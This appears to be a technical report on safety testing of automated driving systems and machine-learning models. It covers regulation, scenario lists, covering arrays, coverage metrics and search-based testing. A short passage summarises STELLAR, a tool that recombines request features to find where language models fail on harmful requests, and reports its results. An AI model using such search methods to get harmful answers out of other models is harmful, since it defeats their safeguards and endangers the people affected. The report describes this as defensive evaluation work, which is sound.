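On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text is a regulation under which authorities approve vehicles. The second is a companion for countries, such as the United States, that work under a different agreement. These countries then decide whether to bring the second text into their own law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

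The rules largely leave it to the manufacturer to argue that coverage is adequate. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also notes that it has no single performance measure.

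Proposed guidance on the rules goes further. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let an authority name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them, including variations at the edge of the operational design domain. Another proposal, from April 2026, covers tests of the car's fall-back response. It encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why they ran the number they did, and it drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

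The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, gives more detail on method. An annex explains how to derive ordinary, critical and failure scenarios from the operational design domain, and how to turn logical scenarios into concrete ones. Neither the UN approach nor the EU one guarantees that a tester has tried any particular combination. Anyone who relies on an approval should ask to see the list of factors and the reasons for any omissions.

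### Experts, ontologies and driving data

The quickest way to list the factors is to ask experts. They can include hazards that no sensor has recorded, such as those they know from accident reports. But they tend to describe simple situations. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, from the French government, notes that the EU's scenarios mostly involve the automated car and one other road user. It adds vehicles that hide the other road user or block the automated car's manoeuvre.

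An *ontology* is a more formal catalogue of the kinds of things that exist in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes one for urban traffic that builds on the six layers. If an ontology includes the relation "tows", a program can apply it to any suitable pair of vehicles and vary the angle between them, which may produce arrangements that no expert would have written down. But someone has to define every relation first, and a program that combines them freely will also produce many nonsensical arrangements.

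The third option is to extract scenarios from recorded traffic, as *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* does with motorway recordings. A program finds each moment when a vehicle's lane number changes, then searches backwards and forwards in time until the vehicle's sideways speed drops below a threshold. The interval between those two points is one lane change, and the researchers can group similar ones. The results reflect how people drive, including which values tend to occur together.

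However, recordings contain few rare events, and a program finds only what its creators designed it to detect. A pickup that stays diagonal across two lanes might never trigger a lane-change detector, because its lane number might never change. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers methods for generating scenarios, found that a lack of good data on rare but critical events was a common complaint. Data is therefore not a neutral substitute for expert judgement.

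The three methods produce different errors, so it makes sense to use them together. Experts can write the first list, an ontology can add the relations, and recordings can show which real situations the list still can't describe.

### Coarse values and impossible combinations

Continuous factors such as distance have to be divided into ranges. Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, divides the starting distance of a cut-in this way and separately records whether the vehicle comes from the left or the right. Coarse ranges keep the number of tests manageable. Six ranges for the gap, four for the difference in speed and three for friction give 72 combinations. Halving the width of every range increases that to 576.

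But a coarse range can group very different situations together. In the cut-in example, a range from 0 to 10 metres includes a gap of 9 metres, where the car could brake in time on a dry road, and a gap of 6 metres, where it would have to brake at about 19 m/s², far beyond what its tyres allow. Boundaries are better placed where the correct response changes, even if that makes the ranges unequal.

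Testing one value per range also assumes that the system behaves consistently within that range. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most were inconsistent. An autopilot could pass a difficult version of a test but fail an easier one, or complete a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail when started partway through it. Testers should therefore try several values within a range, including some near its edges.

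Rules that exclude impossible combinations reduce the number of tests and prevent meaningless failures. For example, an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes, and Menzel and colleagues allow such conditions in a logical scenario. But a rule may also exclude something that is merely unusual. The seemingly safe rule that vehicles travel in the direction they face unless they are reversing would have excluded the Phoenix pickup, which faced backwards while moving forwards with the traffic. A rule that everyone obeys traffic law would also have excluded this case, because the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane. A tester should exclude only what is physically or logically impossible, and write down the reason for each rule so that someone else can challenge it.

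### What a list of factors can miss

The simplest error is to leave out a factor or one of its values. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A list of factors that also omitted such crossings would have produced no tests of them.

Relations between objects are harder to spot. The one that mattered in Phoenix was the angle between the two trucks. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) note that developers usually measure coverage for single factors or for combinations of two or three. They instead draw each scene as a network. Every road user is a point, and the lines between points show who leads, follows, drives alongside or approaches from the opposite direction.

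This captures many arrangements that a table of factors would miss, but it does not include towing. The Phoenix pickup would probably appear as a vehicle closely following the truck or driving beside it. Users can add details such as heading, but only if they realise that these matter.

Timing can also separate a harmless situation from a dangerous one. A car changing lanes is at an angle for only a few seconds, while the Phoenix pickup stayed at an angle, so a list could include how long a vehicle has been angled. The order of events also matters, because a car that brakes and then cuts in poses a different problem from one that cuts in and then brakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses such sequences as logical formulas, which a program can check against a recorded drive.

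Finally, most lists describe one case at a time. A self-driving fleet may handle a single dark traffic light well but still get into trouble when many lights fail together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Lists should therefore include the number of cases occurring at once as a factor, especially if those cases depend on the same limited resource, such as the staff who help stranded cars.

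### Checking the list against past incidents

A tester can roughly estimate how much a list of factors leaves out by trying it on incidents that weren't used to write it and measuring the share it can't describe. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes a similar step for recorded drives, in which engineers assign each scenario to an existing logical scenario or create a new one.

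An incident fits the list only if the scene can be rebuilt from the listed factors and values. To test this, one person should describe the incident using only those factors and values, and a second person, who hasn't read the report, should rebuild the scene from that description. Every object in the Phoenix collisions has a place in the six layers, but if the second person draws a pickup towed in a straight line, the incident doesn't fit. The reviewer should then record whether the list lacked a factor, a value, a relation, the timing or the number of cases, since each needs a different repair.

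Suppose that 6 of 60 incidents don't fit the list. The best estimate is that the list fails to describe 10% of such incidents, with a plausible range of about 4% to 20%. Even if all 60 fit, the list could still fail to describe as many as 5%. After repairing the list, the tester needs new incidents for the next check, because the list has been changed to fit the old ones.

The estimate applies only to incidents like those in the sample. Reports tend to cover collisions better than near misses, and they come from places where fleets already drive. A developer who plans to enter a snowy city should therefore include incidents from snowy cities, even if they involved human drivers or another company's cars.

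## Covering every small combination with few tests

A tester with a list of factors can't test every complete situation, but can test every small combination, such as every pair or triple of values. This takes surprisingly few tests because each test sets all the factors at once and so covers many small combinations.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives the example of a word processor with ten on-off text options, such as bold and underline. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to set them. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten options, and each three can be set in 2³ = 8 ways, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten options, so it covers 120 of these combinations, and eight tests would be enough if no combination occurred twice. With ten options some repetition is unavoidable, but Kuhn and colleagues cover all 960 combinations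 with 13 tests.

A set of tests like this is a *covering array*. If the tests are rows and the factors are columns, all eight settings appear somewhere in any three columns. In general, *k* factors with *v* values each have

C(*k*, *t*) · *v*ᵗ

If each of *k* factors has *v* possible values, there are C(*k*, *t*)*v*ᵗ *t*-way combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. Each test covers C(*k*, *t*) of these combinations, so an array that covers them all needs at least *v*ᵗ tests.

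### Building an array by hand

Suppose a tester has four factors with three values each: the road surface, the light, the vehicle ahead and its angle to the lane. These values can be combined into 81 situations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors.

| Test | Surface | Light | Vehicle ahead | Angle to the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car | Parallel |
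| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Lorry | Diagonal |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Towed pickup | Slight |
| 4 | Wet | Day | Lorry | Slight |
| 5 | Wet | Dusk | Towed pickup | Parallel |
| 6 | Wet | Night | Car | Diagonal |
| 7 | Icy | Day | Towed pickup | Diagonal |
| 8 | Icy | Dusk | Car | Slight |
| 9 | Icy | Night | Lorry | Parallel |

The first two columns of the table list the nine pairs of surface and light. The vehicle column cycles through the three vehicles, starting with the first for the dry tests, the second for the wet tests and the third for the icy ones. The angle column runs parallel, diagonal, slight for the dry tests; slight, parallel, diagonal for the wet tests; and diagonal, slight, parallel for the icy ones. Any two columns then contain all nine pairs of their values.

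Test 7 includes the pair that mattered in Phoenix, a towed vehicle at a diagonal, even though the tester didn't have to suspect that pair. But it includes the pair only on ice and in daylight. If the car drives so slowly on ice that a wrong prediction does no harm, it will pass, and the tester won't see the failure on a dry road. That failure depends on a combination of three values, and the nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 triples.

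A failure in test 7 would also need follow-up. None of its six pairs appears in any other test, so the other results can't show which pair caused the failure. The tester has to rerun the test with one value changed at a time, for example on a dry road or with an ordinary car.

Testers have to specify which combinations are impossible before they build the array, because deleting a test that contains one impossible pair would also remove five possible pairs that no other test covers. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 36 computer configurations, two of which are impossible. Nine tests cover every possible pair without using either. For longer lists, testers use programs such as NIST's free ACTS tool. Its underlying algorithm accepts rules that exclude impossible combinations, according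 to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*. NIST also publishes tables of ready-made arrays.

### Why the number of tests grows slowly

Adding factors to a list costs little, and a short argument about random tests explains why. If a tester sets each on-off factor by tossing a coin, a test has a 1 in 8 chance of including any given three-way combination. The chance that *N* such tests all miss it is (7/8)ᴺ. More generally, the average number of combinations that *N* random tests miss is

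C(*k*, *t*) · *v*ᵗ · (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ.

If this average is below 1, at least one set of *N* tests must miss nothing, because if every set missed something, the average would be at least 1.

For three-way combinations of on-off factors, the average number of misses drops below 1 at 52 tests for ten factors, 69 for twenty and 85 for forty. Doubling the number of factors creates roughly eight times as many triples, but 16 more tests cut the average number of misses by a factor of about eight, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. Good algorithms produce far smaller test sets than this argument guarantees, such as the array of 13. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, report that 33 tests cover every triple for 34 switches, which have about 17 billion settings in all.

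The values of the 20 three-value driving factors from the start of the report form only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. By the same formula, covering all the pairs takes at most 64 tests, and covering all the triples takes at most 274. At one test per second, covering the triples would take under five minutes, compared with 110 years for testing every full combination.

The number of tests is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ, so it grows quickly with the number of values per factor (*v*) and the size of the combinations (*t*). For nine settings of an Android phone, with 172,800 possible configurations, Kuhn and colleagues needed 29 tests to cover all pairs, 137 for triples, 625 for four-way combinations and 9,168 for six-way combinations. A tester who can run only a limited number of tests can therefore add a factor that may not matter more easily than divide every factor into finer ranges.

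### The interaction rule

Covering all triples is reassuring only if few failures need four or more factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure in real software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the failure takes two conditions. The researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

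| Software | Failures analysed | One condition | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | about 65% | about 32% | about 3% |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 26% | 7% |

In the browser and the server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six, and NIST reports that nobody has since found one that does.

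Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the *interaction rule*. One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer need three or more. If every failure needs at most *t* factors, then covering all *t*-way combinations is nearly as good as testing everything. This assumes the tester has chosen sensible values and the order of events doesn't matter.

Missing details in the evidence probably make failures look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs five conditions is harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs a single condition, so complicated failures may be overrepresented among the other 233. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, which made some failures look more complicated than they were.

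An individual program can also depart from the pattern. NIST had a set of 36,626 tests for the events that web browsers handle, such as mouse clicks. An array that covered all pairs found 27 failures, and so did one that covered all triples. An array that covered all four-way combinations found all 72 failures that the full set had found, with only 1,818 tests, about 5% as many. A tester who stopped at triples would have missed more than half of those failures.

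### Does the rule hold for learned systems?

One explanation for the rule is that programmers rarely write a branch that depends on five variables at once, so few bugs can occur in such branches. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker looked at 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. Most depended on only a few variables, in proportions similar to those for failures in untested software.

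Nobody writes the branches of a neural network, and its output can depend on every part of the input at once, so the rule needs separate evidence for learned systems. Some of that evidence is encouraging. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) measured interactions between parts of an input, such as regions of an image, in image classifiers and language models. Of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of *n* parts, only a few had a significant effect on the output. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) found that interactions among few parts carry over from training data to test data better than interactions among many.

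These findings concern pieces of a single input, not factors such as weather and traffic. Even a small number of interactions can include some that involve many parts. If a network does rely on these large interactions, they are the least likely to work on new data, which is a reason to test them.

Learned systems also fail less consistently than ordinary code, where a bug usually causes a failure every time its conditions are met. In a learned system, a dangerous pair of values might raise the failure rate from 1% to 20%, depending on details that nobody listed. A covering array that includes the pair once would miss the problem four times out of five, so testers need several different scenes for each combination.

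### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

If larger combinations add little new, tests of single values and pairs should predict how a model performs on triples. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested this on five models that recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects, objects on the road, traffic signs and questions with the same meaning. They altered the inputs, for example by blurring images or adding typing errors, with each type of alteration applied at five levels of severity.

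Three kinds of change give 216 settings: one with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Arif and colleagues measured accuracy on the 91 settings with at most two changes and trained a random forest, a small statistical model, to predict accuracy on the other 125. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under single changes would be enough, but the random forest can also learn from pairs of changes that lower accuracy more or less than this calculation predicts.

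Across groups of settings, the predictions for three and four changes were off by less than 7% overall, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model than full testing. The error was larger where it mattered most, reaching about 11 percentage points for one task in the group where all three changes were severe. Arif and colleagues note that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair, and that measuring a few triples improves the predictions.

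This supports a weaker version of the interaction rule, in which pairs are a good guide to *average* accuracy under larger combinations. But an average can be accurate and still miss failures on particular inputs. A model that is 90% accurate under fog and 90% accurate under blur might fail on the same images in both cases or on entirely different ones.

### Failures that pairs miss

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked for failures on particular inputs. They gave four open models 1,500 questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blur or low contrast, and each question in five ways, such as swapped letters or stray capitals. Each kind of change had four levels, so every item had 20 altered images and 20 altered questions, which made 400 combinations. The models gave about 2.6 million answers in total.

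The two strongest models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. On these questions, the models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the combined tests, but 29% and 26% of the questions had at least one failure. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" to one question when either the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes occurred together.

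These failures were concentrated on about a quarter of the questions, which failed about seven times each on average, so they were not just random noise. Random failures at the same low rates would have affected more than 80% of the questions over 400 tests. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again. They also checked 71 failures by hand and judged 57 to be valid.

Testing only the most severe changes didn't solve the problem. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum-level changes, 14% and 11% failed under some milder combination. A milder combination can do more harm because each level puts the typing errors in different places, and one wrong letter in an important word can do more damage than several elsewhere. The list of kinds and levels doesn't include the exact position of the error.

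Wan and Wang also tried pairwise covering arrays, with the kind and level of each change as four factors. Arrays of 25 tests found only 53% and 57% of the questions that failed somewhere among the 400 combinations. They missed many because a failure tied to one kind of blur at one level and one kind of typing error at one level depends on all four factors, and each array includes only 25 of the 400 combinations. When Wan and Wang instead chose 25 tests for each question based on where other models had failed, they found about 80%.

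The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more robust. Still, the result weakens the case for testing only pairs in learned systems. A pairwise array is a minimum that needs few tests, and passing it is weak evidence that an individual request is safe.

### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Many testers inherit a set of tests, but they can still measure its *combinatorial coverage*, the share of possible *t*-way combinations that appear in it, as NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains. For example, the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 each set four on-off factors. The factors form six pairs with four possible settings each, which makes 24 two-way combinations. The tests include 19 of these, so their two-way coverage is 79%. They never set the second and third factors differently, so they will miss any failure that occurs only when those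 two factors differ.

In ordinary software, sets of tests that cover more value combinations tend to detect more faults. Qin and colleagues found this by comparing 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects.

For learned systems, a tester with access to the training data can ask a more useful question: which combinations in the test data never occurred in training? The *set-difference coverage* is

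(*t*-way combinations in the test data but not in the training data) / (all *t*-way combinations in the test data).

It is 0 if training included every combination in the test, and 1 if it included none. Unlike the compound divergence used for CFQ, it does not depend on how often each combination occurs.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used this idea to find difficult images. They trained a small network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map where a second network placed similar images close together. They then separated the images with at least one pair of factor values that never occurred among the upright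 digits from the rest.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen | Accuracy, at least one new pair | Images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

At every angle, errors were more frequent on images with new pairs. This doesn't establish that the new pairs caused the errors, because a rotated image can land in a region of the map that no training image reached, which would be a new value rather than a new combination. To see how much the region mattered, Cody and colleagues regrouped the images, putting every image from a region with at least one new pair in the new-pair group. The difference in accuracy at 15 degrees shrank from 15 points to 4, so the specific pairs predicted which images were difficult much better than the regions did.

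Coverage did not correlate with error when the factors left out position on the map, because a digit's loop and darkness barely change when it rotates. Further training on only the images with new pairs did not improve accuracy at rotations of 60, 75 or 90 degrees.

Later work found that the measure's usefulness varies between datasets. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, used six public datasets on subjects such as wine, cars and breast cancer. They replaced the original factors with ones an algorithm had chosen to separate the categories. In 18 comparisons, the best set of new factors was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions in ten, no different in five and worse in three. All three worse results came from a dataset on rice.

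Their comparison is also flawed because it uses groups of different sizes. They measured what share of the combinations in the training data was missing from the correctly classified test items, and did the same for the incorrectly classified ones. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, and an accurate classifier makes few errors, so its errors will lack many combinations just because there are few of them. This could partly explain their finding that the measure works better for more accurate classifiers. A fairer comparison would use groups of equal size.

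### A perfect score with most combinations untested

A test report can give a coverage of 100% without covering the combinations at all. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car with five factors: the car's speed (7 values), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). For their *Scenario Coverage Index*, they calculate the share of each factor's values that the tests include, then average the five shares. Their 1,024 runs included every value of every factor, so the index was

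(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0.

They describe this as 100% coverage of the parameter space. But the five factors have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 complete combinations, and 1,024 runs can include at most 7% of them.

As few as nine runs could be enough for the same perfect score. Suppose every factor takes its lowest value in the first run, its next value in the second, and so on, staying at its highest value once it gets there. The nine runs would include all nine distances and every value of the other factors, but at most 90 of the 485 pairs. The car would travel at its top speed of 50 km/h only when the pedestrian started at least 40 metres away, so no run would test a fast car with a pedestrian close by.

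Chandra Shekar and Arab also classed some combinations as critical, such as a high speed with little time before a collision. The runs included 87% of these, so 13% went untested even though the index was at its maximum.

Their tests may be better than the index suggests. If the values in the 1,024 runs were chosen evenly and independently, the runs almost certainly included all 485 pairs. But readers can't tell this from the index, which would be the same for nine badly chosen runs. A developer should report the share of pairs and triples covered, and list the factors and values used to count them.

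## Sampling by likelihood or searching for failures

A covering array gives a combination that drivers meet every day the same weight as one they meet once in a lifetime. A tester who uses one can claim that the tests included every listed pair or triple, but can't estimate how often the system will fail in use. Two other methods do not cover combinations evenly. Sampling by exposure selects situations in proportion to how often they occur in real use, which gives a failure rate. Searching uses the results so far to choose the next tests, which usually finds more failures but doesn't give a rate.

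### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws *n* situations at random from real use and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 tests without a failure support a claim of less than 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

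The same arithmetic applies to distance. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND, which found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A failure-free distance means little without its confidence level, because higher confidence requires more miles. Betschinske and colleagues give the required distance as −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence, which requires a distance of 1.1 divided by the rate, while 99% confidence requires 4.6 divided by the rate.

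The rule assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests resemble real use. The tester also has to choose the number of tests in advance, because continuing after a failure until the record looks good again gives a bad system extra chances to pass. A plan that allows one failure from the start needs more tests, about 4.7 divided by the failure rate rather than 3 divided by it.

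*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits can make a system look worse than the evidence warrants. Suppose ten types of road each account for a tenth of all driving, and the system passes 300 tests on each. The limit for each type is 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But the 3,000 passed tests together support an overall limit of 0.1%.

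### A one-in-a-million combination

Suppose one in a million of a fleet's encounters involves a vehicle towed at an angle. A random sample of 100,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a sample of 3 million has a 95% chance. Showing that the system fails in fewer than 1% of these tows takes 300 of them, or about 300 million random encounters. Yet a fleet with 10 million encounters a day would meet ten such tows daily.

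A simulator can produce the 300 tows directly. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to combine such tests with road data, using

failures per encounter = frequency of the combination × chance of failure when it occurs.

If driving logs show that angled tows make up at most 2 in a million encounters, and 300 simulations without a failure show that the failure rate on these tows is at most 1%, then angled tows cause a failure in at most 2 in 100 million encounters. If each limit has 95% confidence, their product has at least 90%, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%. The result also depends on the simulated tows resembling real ones.

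### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* extends this idea to a whole set of tests. The tester deliberately includes too many dangerous situations, then corrects for it by giving each result a weight:

weight = share of real use / share of the tests.

Suppose short gaps on wet roads make up 0.1% of encounters, and a tester devotes 500 of 1,000 tests to them.

| | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
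|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap, wet road | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 of 500 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000 encounters. A thousand tests sampled by exposure would include about one short gap on a wet road and would probably show no failures. If failures occur only in that combination, matching the precision of the weighted estimate would take about 625,000 tests sampled by exposure.

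That condition matters because a single failure among the ordinary tests would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%, and 500 ordinary tests without a failure only show that their failure rate is below 0.6%. Importance sampling therefore saves effort on dangers the tester already suspects, but does little to rule out others. Betschinske and colleagues note that choosing what to over-represent gets harder as the number of factors grows. They found no one who had applied the technique to test drives on real roads, though simulation studies often use it.

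### How many future encounters will be new

A tester can also estimate how often a system will meet combinations that are missing from its records. Suppose a log of 100,000 encounters contains 2,000 combinations that occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the share of future encounters with a combination not in the log is

combinations seen exactly once / all encounters = 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%.

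To see why, we can remove each encounter from the log in turn and check whether its combination occurs among the other 99,999. In exactly 2,000 cases it does not. If the next encounter resembles those in the log, it too has about a 2% chance of having a new combination. Good and Turing worked out the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

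*Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives a more general formula that also covers combinations with little data. The share of future encounters involving a combination seen exactly *r* times is about (*r* + 1) times the number of combinations seen *r* + 1 times, divided by the number of encounters in the log. If 1,200 combinations occur exactly twice, those that occur once will account for about 2 × 1,200/100,000, or 2.4%, of future encounters. With the 2% that involve new combinations, about 4.4% of future encounters would involve a combination that appears in the log at most once.

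The estimate assumes that the future resembles the log and that encounters are independent. A move to a snowy city would violate the first assumption. Counting video frames instead of encounters would violate the second, because one tow might appear in hundreds of frames and no longer count as seen once. A log that recorded every encounter twice would give an estimate of 0%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied this way of thinking to machine learning, using data from wearable motion sensors. One of their datasets has 1,533 five-second windows from two people, and each window overlaps the next by half, so the windows are far from independent. The results also depend heavily on the list of factors. Dividing the data by activity alone gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about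 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. A fine enough list would make every encounter new, so a tester should report the list along with the estimate. Pal and colleagues calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which leaves out states that never occurred.

The 2% is also only a total, so it doesn't identify the missing combinations or show how likely each one is, and the system may handle most of them well. But a developer can use it to set a target. If failures on new combinations must occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, and 2% of encounters are new, the system has to succeed on at least 99.5% of the new ones.

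### Searching for failures

A search usually starts with a small set of random tests. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, used one to test automatic emergency brakes in a simulator:

1. Generate 40 random traffic situations from a list of factors and values.
2. Run each one and score it by how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds.
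3. Repeatedly pick three situations at random and keep the most dangerous.
4. Alter the chosen situations by swapping vehicles or pedestrians between them and changing some values at random.
5. Run the new situations and repeat, for five generations in all.

If one near miss involves a fast car and another involves a pedestrian who steps out late, swapping can put both in the same test. Li and colleagues caution that this is only a rule of thumb, because combining two dangerous situations won't necessarily produce a worse one.

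The method also needs a score that gets worse as the search nears a failure. For some combination failures, the score doesn't worsen beforehand. In the toy example of the towed vehicle, the three combinations that the model got right would all have the same perfect score, so a search guided by the score would be no more likely than random sampling to try the fourth.

### Search compared with even coverage

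*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loop to language models. The tool chooses values for factors such as topic, politeness, slang and missing words, and a language model turns them into a request. Another language model scores the answer, and the tool recombines values from the requests that got the worst answers. The researchers used it to test six models on harmful requests and to test two car navigation assistants, one of them BMW's own.

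Given the same amount of time, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, which included random sampling and a covering array for four-way combinations. An expert who had tested such systems for seven years said that two of the nine types of failure in BMW's assistant had not turned up before. In one, small errors in a request made the assistant misread a place name.

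More failures did not always mean more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failing requests together and measured what share of the groups each method had found. These are the results for harmful requests:

| Model | Search | Four-way array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 91% | 91% |
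| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-5-chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |

On four of the six models, random sampling and the array found more kinds of failure than the search did. Sorokin and colleagues say this is because weaker models fail in many ways that are easy to find. That fits most of the table, although DeepSeek-V3 is a large model. The groups also reflect similar requests rather than similar causes, so they are only a rough measure of variety.

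Two other features of the study limit what it shows about combinations. The researchers did not test each value separately, so a misspelling alone may have caused some of the failures. The model that graded the answers also made mistakes, with accuracy scores of 0.79 for harmful requests and 0.71 for navigation, where 1 is perfect. A search for low scores tends to collect answers that the grader wrongly marks down, so a person should check a sample of the failures.

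Klück and colleagues compared the methods on two prototype brakes, AEB1 and AEB2. They distinguished five types of crash: one with the vehicle in front, and a front or side collision with either of two pedestrians.

| Method | AEB1: tests that ended in a crash | AEB1: crash types found | AEB2: tests that ended in a crash | AEB2: crash types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 10 runs of about 1,000 tests | 19.9% | 2–5 per run, 5 in total | 42.1% | 3–4 per run, 4 in total |
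| Random, 10 runs of 978 tests | 4.0% | 2–4 per run, 5 in total | 3.5% | 3–4 per run, 4 in total |
| Array of all pairs, 978 tests | 3.7% | 4 | 7.9% | 5 |
| Array of all triples, 21,418 tests | 8.6% | 5 | 8.9% | 5 |

Only the array of all triples found every type of crash on both braking systems. The search missed some types because it concentrated on the crashes that were easiest to cause. On AEB1, these involved a pedestrian crossing from the right, who could be hidden behind parked vehicles. The search kept producing variations of that crash and seldom produced one with the pedestrian crossing from the left. It also covered only about 75% of all pairs, slightly fewer than random sampling did.

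On AEB2, the array of triples produced 286 front collisions with the pedestrian from the left, while the search and random sampling produced none in about 19,000 tests combined. Random sampling missed these crashes too, so the search's narrow focus can't be the whole explanation. The researchers drew random values, then discarded impossible combinations, which may have left few random tests with the arrangement of pedestrians needed for these crashes.

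The comparison is less favourable to arrays when the number of tests is taken into account. The array of triples had more than 20 times as many tests as a single search run, and twice as many as all ten runs together. On AEB1, only two of its 21,418 tests produced a crash into the vehicle in front, so another array of the same kind might have missed that crash type. The search produced it five times in fewer than 10,000 tests. The array of pairs, which had about as many tests as a single search run, found more crash types than a typical run on both brakes, but it missed this one.

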